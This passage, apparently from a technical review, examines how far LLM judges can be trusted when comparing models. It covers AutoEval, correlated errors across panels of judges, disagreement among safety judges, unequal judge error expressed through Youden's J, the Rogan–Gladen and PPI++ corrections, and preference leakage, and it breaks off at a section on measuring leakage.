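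The judges also tended to err in the same direction on some models. Most overrated the model Athene-70B, often placing it first. They underrated a GPT-4 model from June 2023, which human voters ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

The strongest recent result comes from Arena, which wanted to rank new models before enough people had voted on them. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of votes. Arena has the new model answer real prompts from the site that another model has already answered. The reward model then estimates the probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. Arena combines these simulated votes with human votes on other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

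To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released afterwards. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. AutoEval can therefore detect fairly small differences, since a model 10 points ahead on Arena's Elo-type scale wins only about 51.4% of comparisons. However, Arena was testing its own product, and the reward model had learned from the same population of voters that supplied the reference ranking. Training on those voters is appropriate for predicting their preferences, but it gives AutoEval an advantage that other judges lack.

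Judges also do well when they can check an answer against the correct one. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent reasoning models 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, along with the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure partly measures the judges' agreement with each other, because the researchers settled 553 of the 600 labels by a vote of at least 90% among the judge set-ups and only the other 47 by hand. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct, although such mistakes should be uncommon when the judge can see the right answer.

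The same study found that judges with nearly identical accuracy could make opposite kinds of error. One may mostly pass bad answers while another mostly rejects good ones. Switching the judge model changed the share of errors that favoured a wrong answer by as much as 56.1 percentage points.

Agreement is weaker on some other tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets and found that reliability varied substantially with the property being judged and the expertise of the human raters. On marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that rank correlations between automated judges and human panels were typically no higher than 0.35, and that changing the judge often changed how the models ranked.

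### Models of similar quality

Method papers usually compare close variants of one model, where a judge like AutoEval is least informative. Arena reports that models within five points of each other are statistically indistinguishable even with live votes, so a judge has no reliable human ranking of them to match.

The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert AlpacaEval scores to the same scale. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reported a lead over DPO of half a percentage point at a win rate near 25%, which converts to about five points. A lead of two percentage points at the same win rate converts to about 18 points. AutoEval could probably rank two models correctly if people's judgments put them that far apart. But researchers who have only a judge's scores know the gap that the judge found, which may differ from the gap that people would find.

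Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured how reliable such a gap is. They calculated tau between several benchmarks and Chatbot Arena's human ranking, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with close benchmark scores. They defined "close" by the typical improvement that recent papers had reported on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Typical reported gain | Tau, pairs within that gain |
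|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.815 | 2 points | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.869 means the benchmark and the voters order about 93% of pairs the same way. At a tau of 0.196 they agree on about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. A typical published gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

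Even a perfect judge would have scored lower on the close pairs, because the human ranking of those pairs is uncertain. The study's pairs also often came from different developers, whereas two versions of the same model may be similar enough for some of the judge's biases to cancel out. Small gaps in method papers could therefore be more trustworthy than gaps of the same size in the table. This is less likely if the new training method changed features that affect the judge's decisions, such as length and formatting, as preference training often does.

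Xu and colleagues also tested the practice of comparing every model with one fixed opponent. Using 55,000 published human votes, they ranked models only by their results against a single reference model, and did this for ten different reference models. The correlations with Chatbot Arena's full ranking ran from 0.40 to 0.58. The lowest came from using the GPT-4 preview model of November 2023, which is AlpacaEval 2's standard opponent. Each of these rankings used only a small part of the votes, which would lower the correlations even if the choice of opponent made no difference. Still, if a very strong opponent beats two weak models on nearly every prompt, the results are little help in telling which of the two is better.

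Using several opponents may improve agreement with human rankings. WildBench, another LLM-judge benchmark, averages each model's results against three opponents. For models within two points of each other, this combined score had a tau of 0.455 with the human ranking, while the scores against each opponent alone had taus of −0.43, −0.33 and 0. But fewer than 15 pairs were that close, and the combined score needs three times as many judgments as a score against one opponent. Varying the opponents on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of judgments had no consistent benefit.

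### Replacing one judge with another

A research team without human labels can still repeat its evaluation with a judge from another company. If both judges favour the new method, the result seems more reliable. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how well this check works. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, judging prompt and analysis code before collecting any of the verdicts they reported.

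The data were 4,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, made between April and July 2025. In each, one visitor voted for one of two answers. The comparisons covered nine models in 33 pairs, with about 120 votes per pair. Five judges from three companies evaluated every comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A model won if the judge chose it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

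Han and Kim predicted that agreement on individual verdicts would be low, with a median kappa below 0.6, but that the rankings would agree closely, with a median tau above 0.8. They were right about the verdicts, where the median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau for the rankings was only 0.67.

The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs for which human votes showed a statistically significant winner. It gives the number of these pairs on which the judge also found a significant winner, and how often the judge's winner was the model people preferred.

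| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 20 of 21 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku are good examples of noise averaging out. They agreed only modestly with individual voters, yet they got almost every significant pair right. Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of verdicts to see how many it took to reproduce the direction of the full human vote at least 95% of the time. For these two judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of 23 pairs, while eight of the pairs took 50 or more human votes.

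For the other three judges, more verdicts often did not help. Even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet's verdicts failed to settle on the human result for 6 of the 23 pairs, Opus's for 8 and Luna's for 16. Luna's errors clearly favored Anthropic's models, which it scored 0.245 higher than the voters did on a scale from 0 to 1. The voters had put the three Anthropic models in the last three places.

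The small judges were closer to Arena's voters than Opus and Sonnet were, but this does not make them better judges, because the voters reward presentation as well as accuracy. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness, though they cannot test this with their data.

The replication analysis used the three inexpensive judges, one from each company. Precision is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match the human conclusion, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs that yield any conclusion. Average precision was 0.80 for single judges and 0.90 when two judges had to agree.

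All of this gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were right on the same 22 of 23 pairs and reached the same wrong conclusion on the other, so requiring them to agree did not improve accuracy. When either of them was paired with Luna, seven of eight shared conclusions were correct, compared with 7 of 14 for Luna alone. But those eight conclusions covered only 35% of the 23 pairs. The research team would have had no result for the other 15, although Haiku or Flash-Lite alone would have got nearly all of them right.

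When two judges agree, a team cannot tell whether the second judge filtered out a bad judge's errors or just repeated the first judge's findings, including any mistake they share. A team comparing dozens of models might notice that most of its conclusions failed to replicate and suspect one of the judges. A method paper often has only one or two comparisons that matter, which is too few to reveal this pattern.

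The study's main limit is that each comparison has only one vote. People disagree about answers, so even an ideal judge would often differ from the person who voted. If one voter matches the majority of readers 75% of the time, a judge that always sides with the majority can reach a kappa of only 0.5. Han and Kim also excluded human ties but allowed the judges to return them, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement and lowered kappa further. Both problems affect the rankings less because the rankings pool many votes.

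With only one vote per comparison, it is also hard to tell whether the judges make the same mistakes. In the 2,351 comparisons where all three inexpensive judges chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may sometimes have made an unusual choice that any sensible judge would reject. The same doubt applies to an Arena analysis that Han and Kim cite, in which unanimous verdicts from twelve judges matched the voter only 60.6% of the time.

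Nine models are also too few to estimate tau precisely, and the benefit of replication depends entirely on Luna. That judge ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The registered plan included a sixth judge, but the researchers dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. The study used one judging prompt and did not test replication between large models from different companies.

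### Adding more judges

Some researchers use a panel of judges and take a majority vote. If each judge is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), 66 models judged one another, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether judges' errors are independent. In the main task, nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human labels for that pair. With so many labels, one unusual human labeller cannot make all the judges appear wrong.

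To express the result as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

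The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and the difficulty of particular items explained only a small part of the difference. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly improved the result.

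The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this task and better on the three others that Kohli tried. In one of those, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two answers, as in most method evaluations. The best judge scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%. But researchers can't know which judge is best without human labels. On the main task, the nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel's 72.0% was a useful improvement over picking one at random. All of Kohli's tasks had fixed options, and errors may be less correlated when judges grade long answers.

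A majority vote can even hide the one judge that is right. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two answers to a coding problem, one correct but terse and the other polished but with a fatal bug. An expert judge prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooling their verdicts equally gives the correct answer a win rate of 31%. The researchers therefore propose a statistical model that estimates each judge's own ranking as well as the consensus, so that such disagreements remain visible.

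A panel of judges works best against errors that only one judge makes. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges on safety comparisons and found that panels agreed better with people than single judges did. But irrelevant features such as apologetic wording still affected even the best panels. If a new training method makes a model apologise more often, every judge on the panel may overrate it.

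### Safety scores from different judges

Safety papers often report the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and a judge usually decides which responses count as harmful. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) explain that the field has no common judge. Some teams train their own classifier, some use one of several published ones, some prompt a general-purpose model, and some do not say how they judged the responses. If one paper reports a 20% rate of harmful responses and another reports 30%, the difference may come from the judges.

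Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used safety judges on more than five million responses. One was the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the other came from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The two judges' results differed by up to 25% for some attack methods and by up to 24% for some models. The size of the disagreement varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B base.

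Rewording a judge's instructions can matter as much as replacing the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of this variation came from differences in phrasing among prompts with the same structure and style.

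Across the 12 prompts, the measured rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful, and by about five points or less in every other category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges often reached contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that the amount of disagreement depended on the safety criterion.

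Grading both models in a comparison with the same judge and prompt avoids part of this problem. In Zhang's experiment, the average tau between the rankings from different prompts was 0.89, and the safest and least safe models kept their ranks. Models in the middle often changed order, and the size of a difference was much less stable than its direction. For example, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was about 10 points above GPT-4.1's with one prompt and 32 points above it with another. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which prompt was most accurate.

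The variation that Beyer and colleagues found among models with the same base is a more serious problem for method papers. If two judges differed by the same amount on every model, either judge would give the same comparison between models. When the amount differs between variants, the choice of judge can decide which training method appears safer.

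## When the judge errs more on one model than on the other

Beyer and colleagues found that two safety judges disagreed more on some models than on others, so at least one of the judges distorts some models' scores more than others'. This unequal error violates premise 4. A short formula shows how it changes a reported gain. Researchers can remove the distortion with statistical corrections if they have labelled some answers from each model, but the corrected result is often too imprecise to tell whether a small difference is real.

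### From true accuracy to pass rate

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and a reference standard settles which answers are really good. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. Call the model's true accuracy θ. A share θ of its answers are good, and the judge passes them at a rate equal to its sensitivity. The other 1 − θ are bad, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. The pass rate *p* is the sum:

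p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Collecting the terms in θ gives a simpler form:

p = θ × J + (1 − specificity)

When true accuracy rises by one point, the pass rate therefore rises by J points. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is 0, the pass rate is the same for every model, regardless of accuracy. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0, even though it would grade 90% of answers correctly for a model that is 90% accurate.

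If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B, the last term cancels when one pass rate is subtracted from the other:

p_A − p_B = J × (θ_A − θ_B)

When the judge errs equally on both models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J. The judge in the earlier example passed 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so its J was 0.5 and a ten-point improvement showed up as five points. The order of the models reverses only if J is below zero, which means the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones.

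Each model's score can still be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates that of any model above 75%. These errors don't undermine a claim that only says one model beats another, provided the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both.

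The formula also covers preferences in direct comparisons, where θ is the share of prompts on which people prefer the new model's answer to the baseline's. Sensitivity is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the new model's answer, and specificity is how often it agrees when they prefer the baseline's. If people prefer each model's answer on half the prompts, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives the new model a 60% win rate. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where the opponent is usually a third model, the judge has one sensitivity and specificity for the new model and another for the baseline.

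### A loss that looks like a gain

Suppose the baseline is correct 60% of the time and the new model 58%. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. It rejects 80% of the baseline's wrong answers but only 60% of the new model's, which are more persuasive.

| Per 100 answers | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 60 | 58 |
| Good answers the judge passes | 54 | 52.2 |
| Bad answers | 40 | 42 |
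| Bad answers the judge passes | 8 | 16.8 |
| Pass rate | 62% | 69% |

The judge's scores show a gain of seven points when the true change is a loss of two. Over both models together, the judge agrees with the reference standard on 82% of answers, which would pass as good validation in many papers. A smaller difference in error rates can also make a loss look like a gain. If the judge's specificity on the new model fell from 80% to just under 77%, the two-point loss would appear as a small gain.

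*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a simple way to find the source of the false gain, which is to subtract, for each model, the share of answers the judge wrongly rejects from the share it wrongly passes. The judge inflates the baseline's score by 8 − 6 = 2 points and the new model's by 16.8 − 5.8 = 11 points. The nine-point difference accounts for the gap between the reported gain of seven points and the real loss of two. Epidemiologists have worked with this result since the 1950s, because a diagnostic test that errs more in one group of patients distorts any comparison between the groups.

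In papers on training methods, a judge can err more on one model than on the other because the judge is related to one of them or because one of them was trained to score well with a judge.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the pass-rate formula can be solved for true accuracy:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges in November 2025. Their method needs a calibration set, a sample of answers with both a human label and a verdict from the judge. Researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from this sample and put them into the formula along with the pass rate on the full test.

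In the example, correcting each model with the judge's error rates on that model recovers the truth:

- Baseline: (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.60
- New model: (0.69 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.58

Measuring the judge's error rates only on the baseline avoids the expense of labelling every new model's answers, but reusing those rates can enlarge a false gain. With the baseline's rates, the new model's corrected accuracy is (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.70, and the false gain grows from seven points to ten. When both models are corrected with the same rates, the specificity terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the reported difference divided by J. This undoes the shrinkage that occurs when the judge errs equally on both models. As long as J is positive, though, it can widen a gap but never reverse it, so it magnifies the effect of unequal error.

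The correction assumes that the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same in the calibration set as in the test. The share of good answers can differ between the two, which is useful when a team collects its labels in advance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two datasets. They suggest correcting each group of answers separately, for example short and long ones. That would help if length caused the unequal error, but a new training method may also change a feature that nobody has thought to measure.

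Even when the assumption holds, the correction adds uncertainty. For a single model, the approximate variance is

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here *n* is the number of test answers, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set. Grading more test answers shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the calibration labels. Dividing by J² means a judge with a J of 0.5 doubles the margin of error.

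Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six early models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average error in every model's win rate close to zero. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide can distinguish models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, but usually not two variants of DPO.

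The correction did not always improve rankings. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw scores never matched the full human ranking of the six models, while corrected scores matched it in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced the share of trials with a full match from 86% to 46%, because noise from the small calibration set outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the share from 61% to 75%.

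A team with human labels could also ignore the judge and average the labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, however many answers the judge grades. Even then, the correction does better only for accuracies near the middle of the scale. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, where the verdicts were easier, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

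### Prediction-powered inference

Another family of corrections starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. In its tuned form, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced, the estimate of a model's accuracy is

θ = (human score on labelled answers) + λ × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

Suppose people label 200 of the new model's answers and find 57% of them good. The judge passes 68% of those answers and 69% of the rest. The labelled sample was probably slightly harder than average, so the estimate should move up a little. With λ at 1 it becomes 58%. With λ at 0 it stays at 57% and the judge has no influence. The judge's pass rates are far too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between them.

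PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge has graded far more answers than people have labelled, the best value is roughly

λ = θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p)]

As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this tuned estimate is essentially never worse than one that uses only the labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula instead divides by J, so it magnifies noise when the judge is poor. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be.

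In the worked example, suppose a team labels 200 answers from each model, and the judge grades another 805 from each. If the team treats the two models' results as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 points with Rogan–Gladen, 10 with the labels alone and 8 with PPI++. None of these methods is precise enough to confirm that the new model is two points worse. But a typical PPI++ interval would run from about −10 to +6 points, which is enough to reject the judge's seven-point gain.

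The drawback is a stricter assumption, that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. If a team deliberately labels hard cases, or labels one model's answers and applies the result to another's, the estimate can be biased. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured this trade-off with a related method, which learns to convert the judge's graded score into a predicted label. On Chatbot Arena preferences, its intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. They then changed the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%. Their method was off by 14 points in each case, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within one point of the truth on average.

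PPI++ cannot simply reuse one model's labels for another either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) considered a version that uses human labels from model C to estimate the accuracy of model A. If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, the models' pass rates differ by J × (θ_A − θ_C), so the formula gives the right answer only when λ is 1/J. With that value, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula, which tends to magnify any mismatch between the models. To protect a comparison from unequal error, a team therefore has to label answers from both arms.

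### Simulations and exam questions

Fiedler first compared the methods in simulations where one model's true accuracy was five percentage points higher than the other's and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model. One series varied the judge's overall quality but kept J 0.05 higher on the better model, so the judge was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate on that model's answers. The shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often even when the judge was moderately good, and they missed it more often as J fell.

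In the other series, J was 0.3 on the weaker model, and the gap in J between the models started at zero. With no gap, the judge's error rates were the same on both models, and the raw scores showed a lead of about 1.5 points instead of five. As the gap widened, the shared correction became steadily more biased, and when the gap reached 0.3 it was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates for each model avoided most of the bias but was very imprecise. The intervals from PPI++ contained the truth about 95% of the time throughout both series.

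The simulated data satisfied the assumptions behind the model-specific corrections, so Fiedler also tried real answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged their answers. Each judge saw the question and the model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer.

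Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone, as a team might if it already had labels for its current model. The last two columns of the table use labels for both models. All results are in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge, and positive numbers mean that Gemma was ahead.

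| Subject | True difference | Raw judge scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

In biology, Gemma answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. The shared correction then put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%. The 95% interval for the corrected difference, Gemma minus Qwen, ran from −49 to −19 points, so a researcher would have been confident that Qwen was much better. The formula predicts a difference of about −33 points, which is the raw gap of −12.7 divided by the judge's J on Qwen's answers, 0.38.

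The judge's sensitivity differed more between the models than its specificity did, although Fiedler emphasizes its low specificity on Gemma's answers. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. In the worked example, the problem was instead that the judge passed bad answers, and either kind of imbalance can reverse a comparison.

Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but produced an interval from −64 to +53, because J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09 and might have been zero. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.2 points, about three times the true figure, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5 that excluded the true lead. A version that used half as many labels gave 14.9, and its interval also excluded the true lead.

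The labelled sample is probably the reason. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, and Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to almost the same overestimate, 13.3 points, which is what we would expect if the labels were responsible. PPI++ can keep a bad judge from distorting an estimate, but it can't correct for a labelled sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

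The mathematics results were a near-tie like those in many method papers, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. The judges were better here, with J between 0.40 and 0.67, but both judges' raw scores put Gemma about four points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The shared correction roughly doubled this false gap with Mistral Large as the judge and increased it by half with Gemma 4 as the judge. PPI++ estimated a difference within about one point of zero for both judges, and its intervals contained the true value.

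In law, the raw scores gave almost exactly the right difference by luck. The judge passed about 70% of both models' answers when only about a third were correct, and its J was below 0.2. If its error rates had been the same for both models, a true lead of 2.6 points would have shown up as about 0.4. Most of the reported 2.5-point lead therefore came from differences in the judge's errors that favoured the better model.

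This evidence covers only four subjects and two models, which come from different companies. Some of the measured errors may have been fair verdicts, because the answer key checked only the final letter and a model can choose the right letter through weak reasoning. Both judges rejected 25% of Gemma's correct biology answers, which suggests that the cause was something about those answers rather than a quirk of one judge.

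### Finding out whether the errors are equal

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately on each model's answers and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. In biology, this would have given clear warning, because ΔJ was −0.29 with Mistral Large and its interval was far from zero. In mathematics, the intervals for both judges included zero but the raw comparison was still wrong, so an interval that includes zero is not enough to trust a near-tie. Fiedler therefore treats ΔJ only as a warning sign.

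Sensitivity and specificity can also change in opposite directions and leave J the same. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 on another. J is 0.6 for both. If each model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 66% of the first model's answers and 46% of the second's, a gap of 20 points between equally accurate models.

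The closest real counterpart to the worked example comes from Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large passed 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, a clear difference in specificity. Its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's answers, which partly offset the difference in J. The interval for ΔJ included zero, so anyone who checked only ΔJ could have missed the problem. Both the lower specificity and the higher sensitivity raised Gemma's score relative to Qwen's, and the judge reported a 9.3-point lead for Gemma when the true lead was 1.2 points.

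A more direct check is to grade both arms with the reference standard on the same prompts and see whether the reported difference remains. Crayton did this for a study of how follow-up prompts affect models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer that combined fixed rules with an LLM judge checked the answers for unsupported claims. The arms were different follow-up prompts, but the arithmetic is the same as for different models.

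In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, Crayton could not rule out that this spread was due to chance. A comparison of 300 matched pairs of responses gave a firmer result. A prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral one by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero.

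Two other comparisons kept their direction, and the scorer's estimate for one of them was almost exactly right. Unequal error therefore inflated some results in this study without reversing any. Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt, which gave a 95% interval of −15 to +20 points. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study measures disagreement with that model, not with people.

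Landesberg and Narayan offer some evidence that a judge's errors can be stable across related models. They had five versions of Llama answer 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts: a baseline, a second run of the same model, a larger model, a version with a different system prompt, and one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. They used the baseline's answers to learn how to convert the judge's scores into reference scores, then tested whether the conversion was right on average for each of the other versions.

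The judge scored every version accurately except the unhelpful one, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful version still ranked last. Across repeated samples of different sizes, the raw judge scores put 91% of pairs in the right order, and the best correction raised this to 94%. One of the ten pairs compared a model with itself, so few of the remaining mistakes could have involved large differences.

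These results favour the judge more than Fiedler's do, perhaps because the Llama versions were more alike than Gemma and Qwen were. But GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 come from the same company, and the test would miss any bias they share. None of the Llama versions had been trained on the judge's preferences, so the study doesn't show whether the judge's errors would have stayed equal if one had.

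## Judges related to the model they grade

A judge may err more on one model than on another because it shares an origin with the first. Suppose the judge is GPT-4o. If it overrates its own answers, it shows self-preference. If it overrates answers from GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, it shows family preference. A small open model from another family, such as Mistral 7B, may have learned to write from GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o overrates that model for this reason, the bias is called preference leakage. The model that wrote the training answers is the generator, and the model that learned from them is the student.

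Google warned in guidance published in October 2026 that judges may score related models more highly, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. For papers on training methods, leakage is usually the main concern, because it can raise the score of one arm alone. The judge seldom grades its own answers in either arm, since the policy tends to be a small open model and the judge a large commercial one. AlpacaEval is a partial exception, because its judge is also the fixed opponent. Self-preference there lowers both arms' win rates, and much of the effect disappears when the paper subtracts one from the other.

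### How leakage enters a method paper

A hypothetical team has a new method for producing training answers. An open model drafts, criticises and revises each answer, and the team trains a copy of Mistral 7B on the results. For the baseline, the team trains another copy on answers that people wrote to the same prompts. The team chooses GPT-4o as the judge because the project doesn't otherwise use any OpenAI models.

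However, the open model's developers had fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-4o. It picked up some of GPT-4o's habits, such as a certain tone and frequent headed lists, and the student learned them too. As the judge, GPT-4o prefers the student's answers partly because of those habits. The team reports a gain from its recipe and states, in good faith, that the judge had nothing to do with the training data.

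Leakage would matter much less if both models had learned from the same data, as in many papers that compare preference optimisation methods. Both would pick up the judge's habits, and most of the effect would cancel out. Some of it would remain if the new method fitted the training data more closely than the baseline.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites six studies that used the same model or related ones to produce training data and to evaluate the model trained on it. The paper also reports that models trained on GPT output, including Vicuna and Alpaca, were evaluated on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all used GPT-4 as the judge.

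### Measuring leakage

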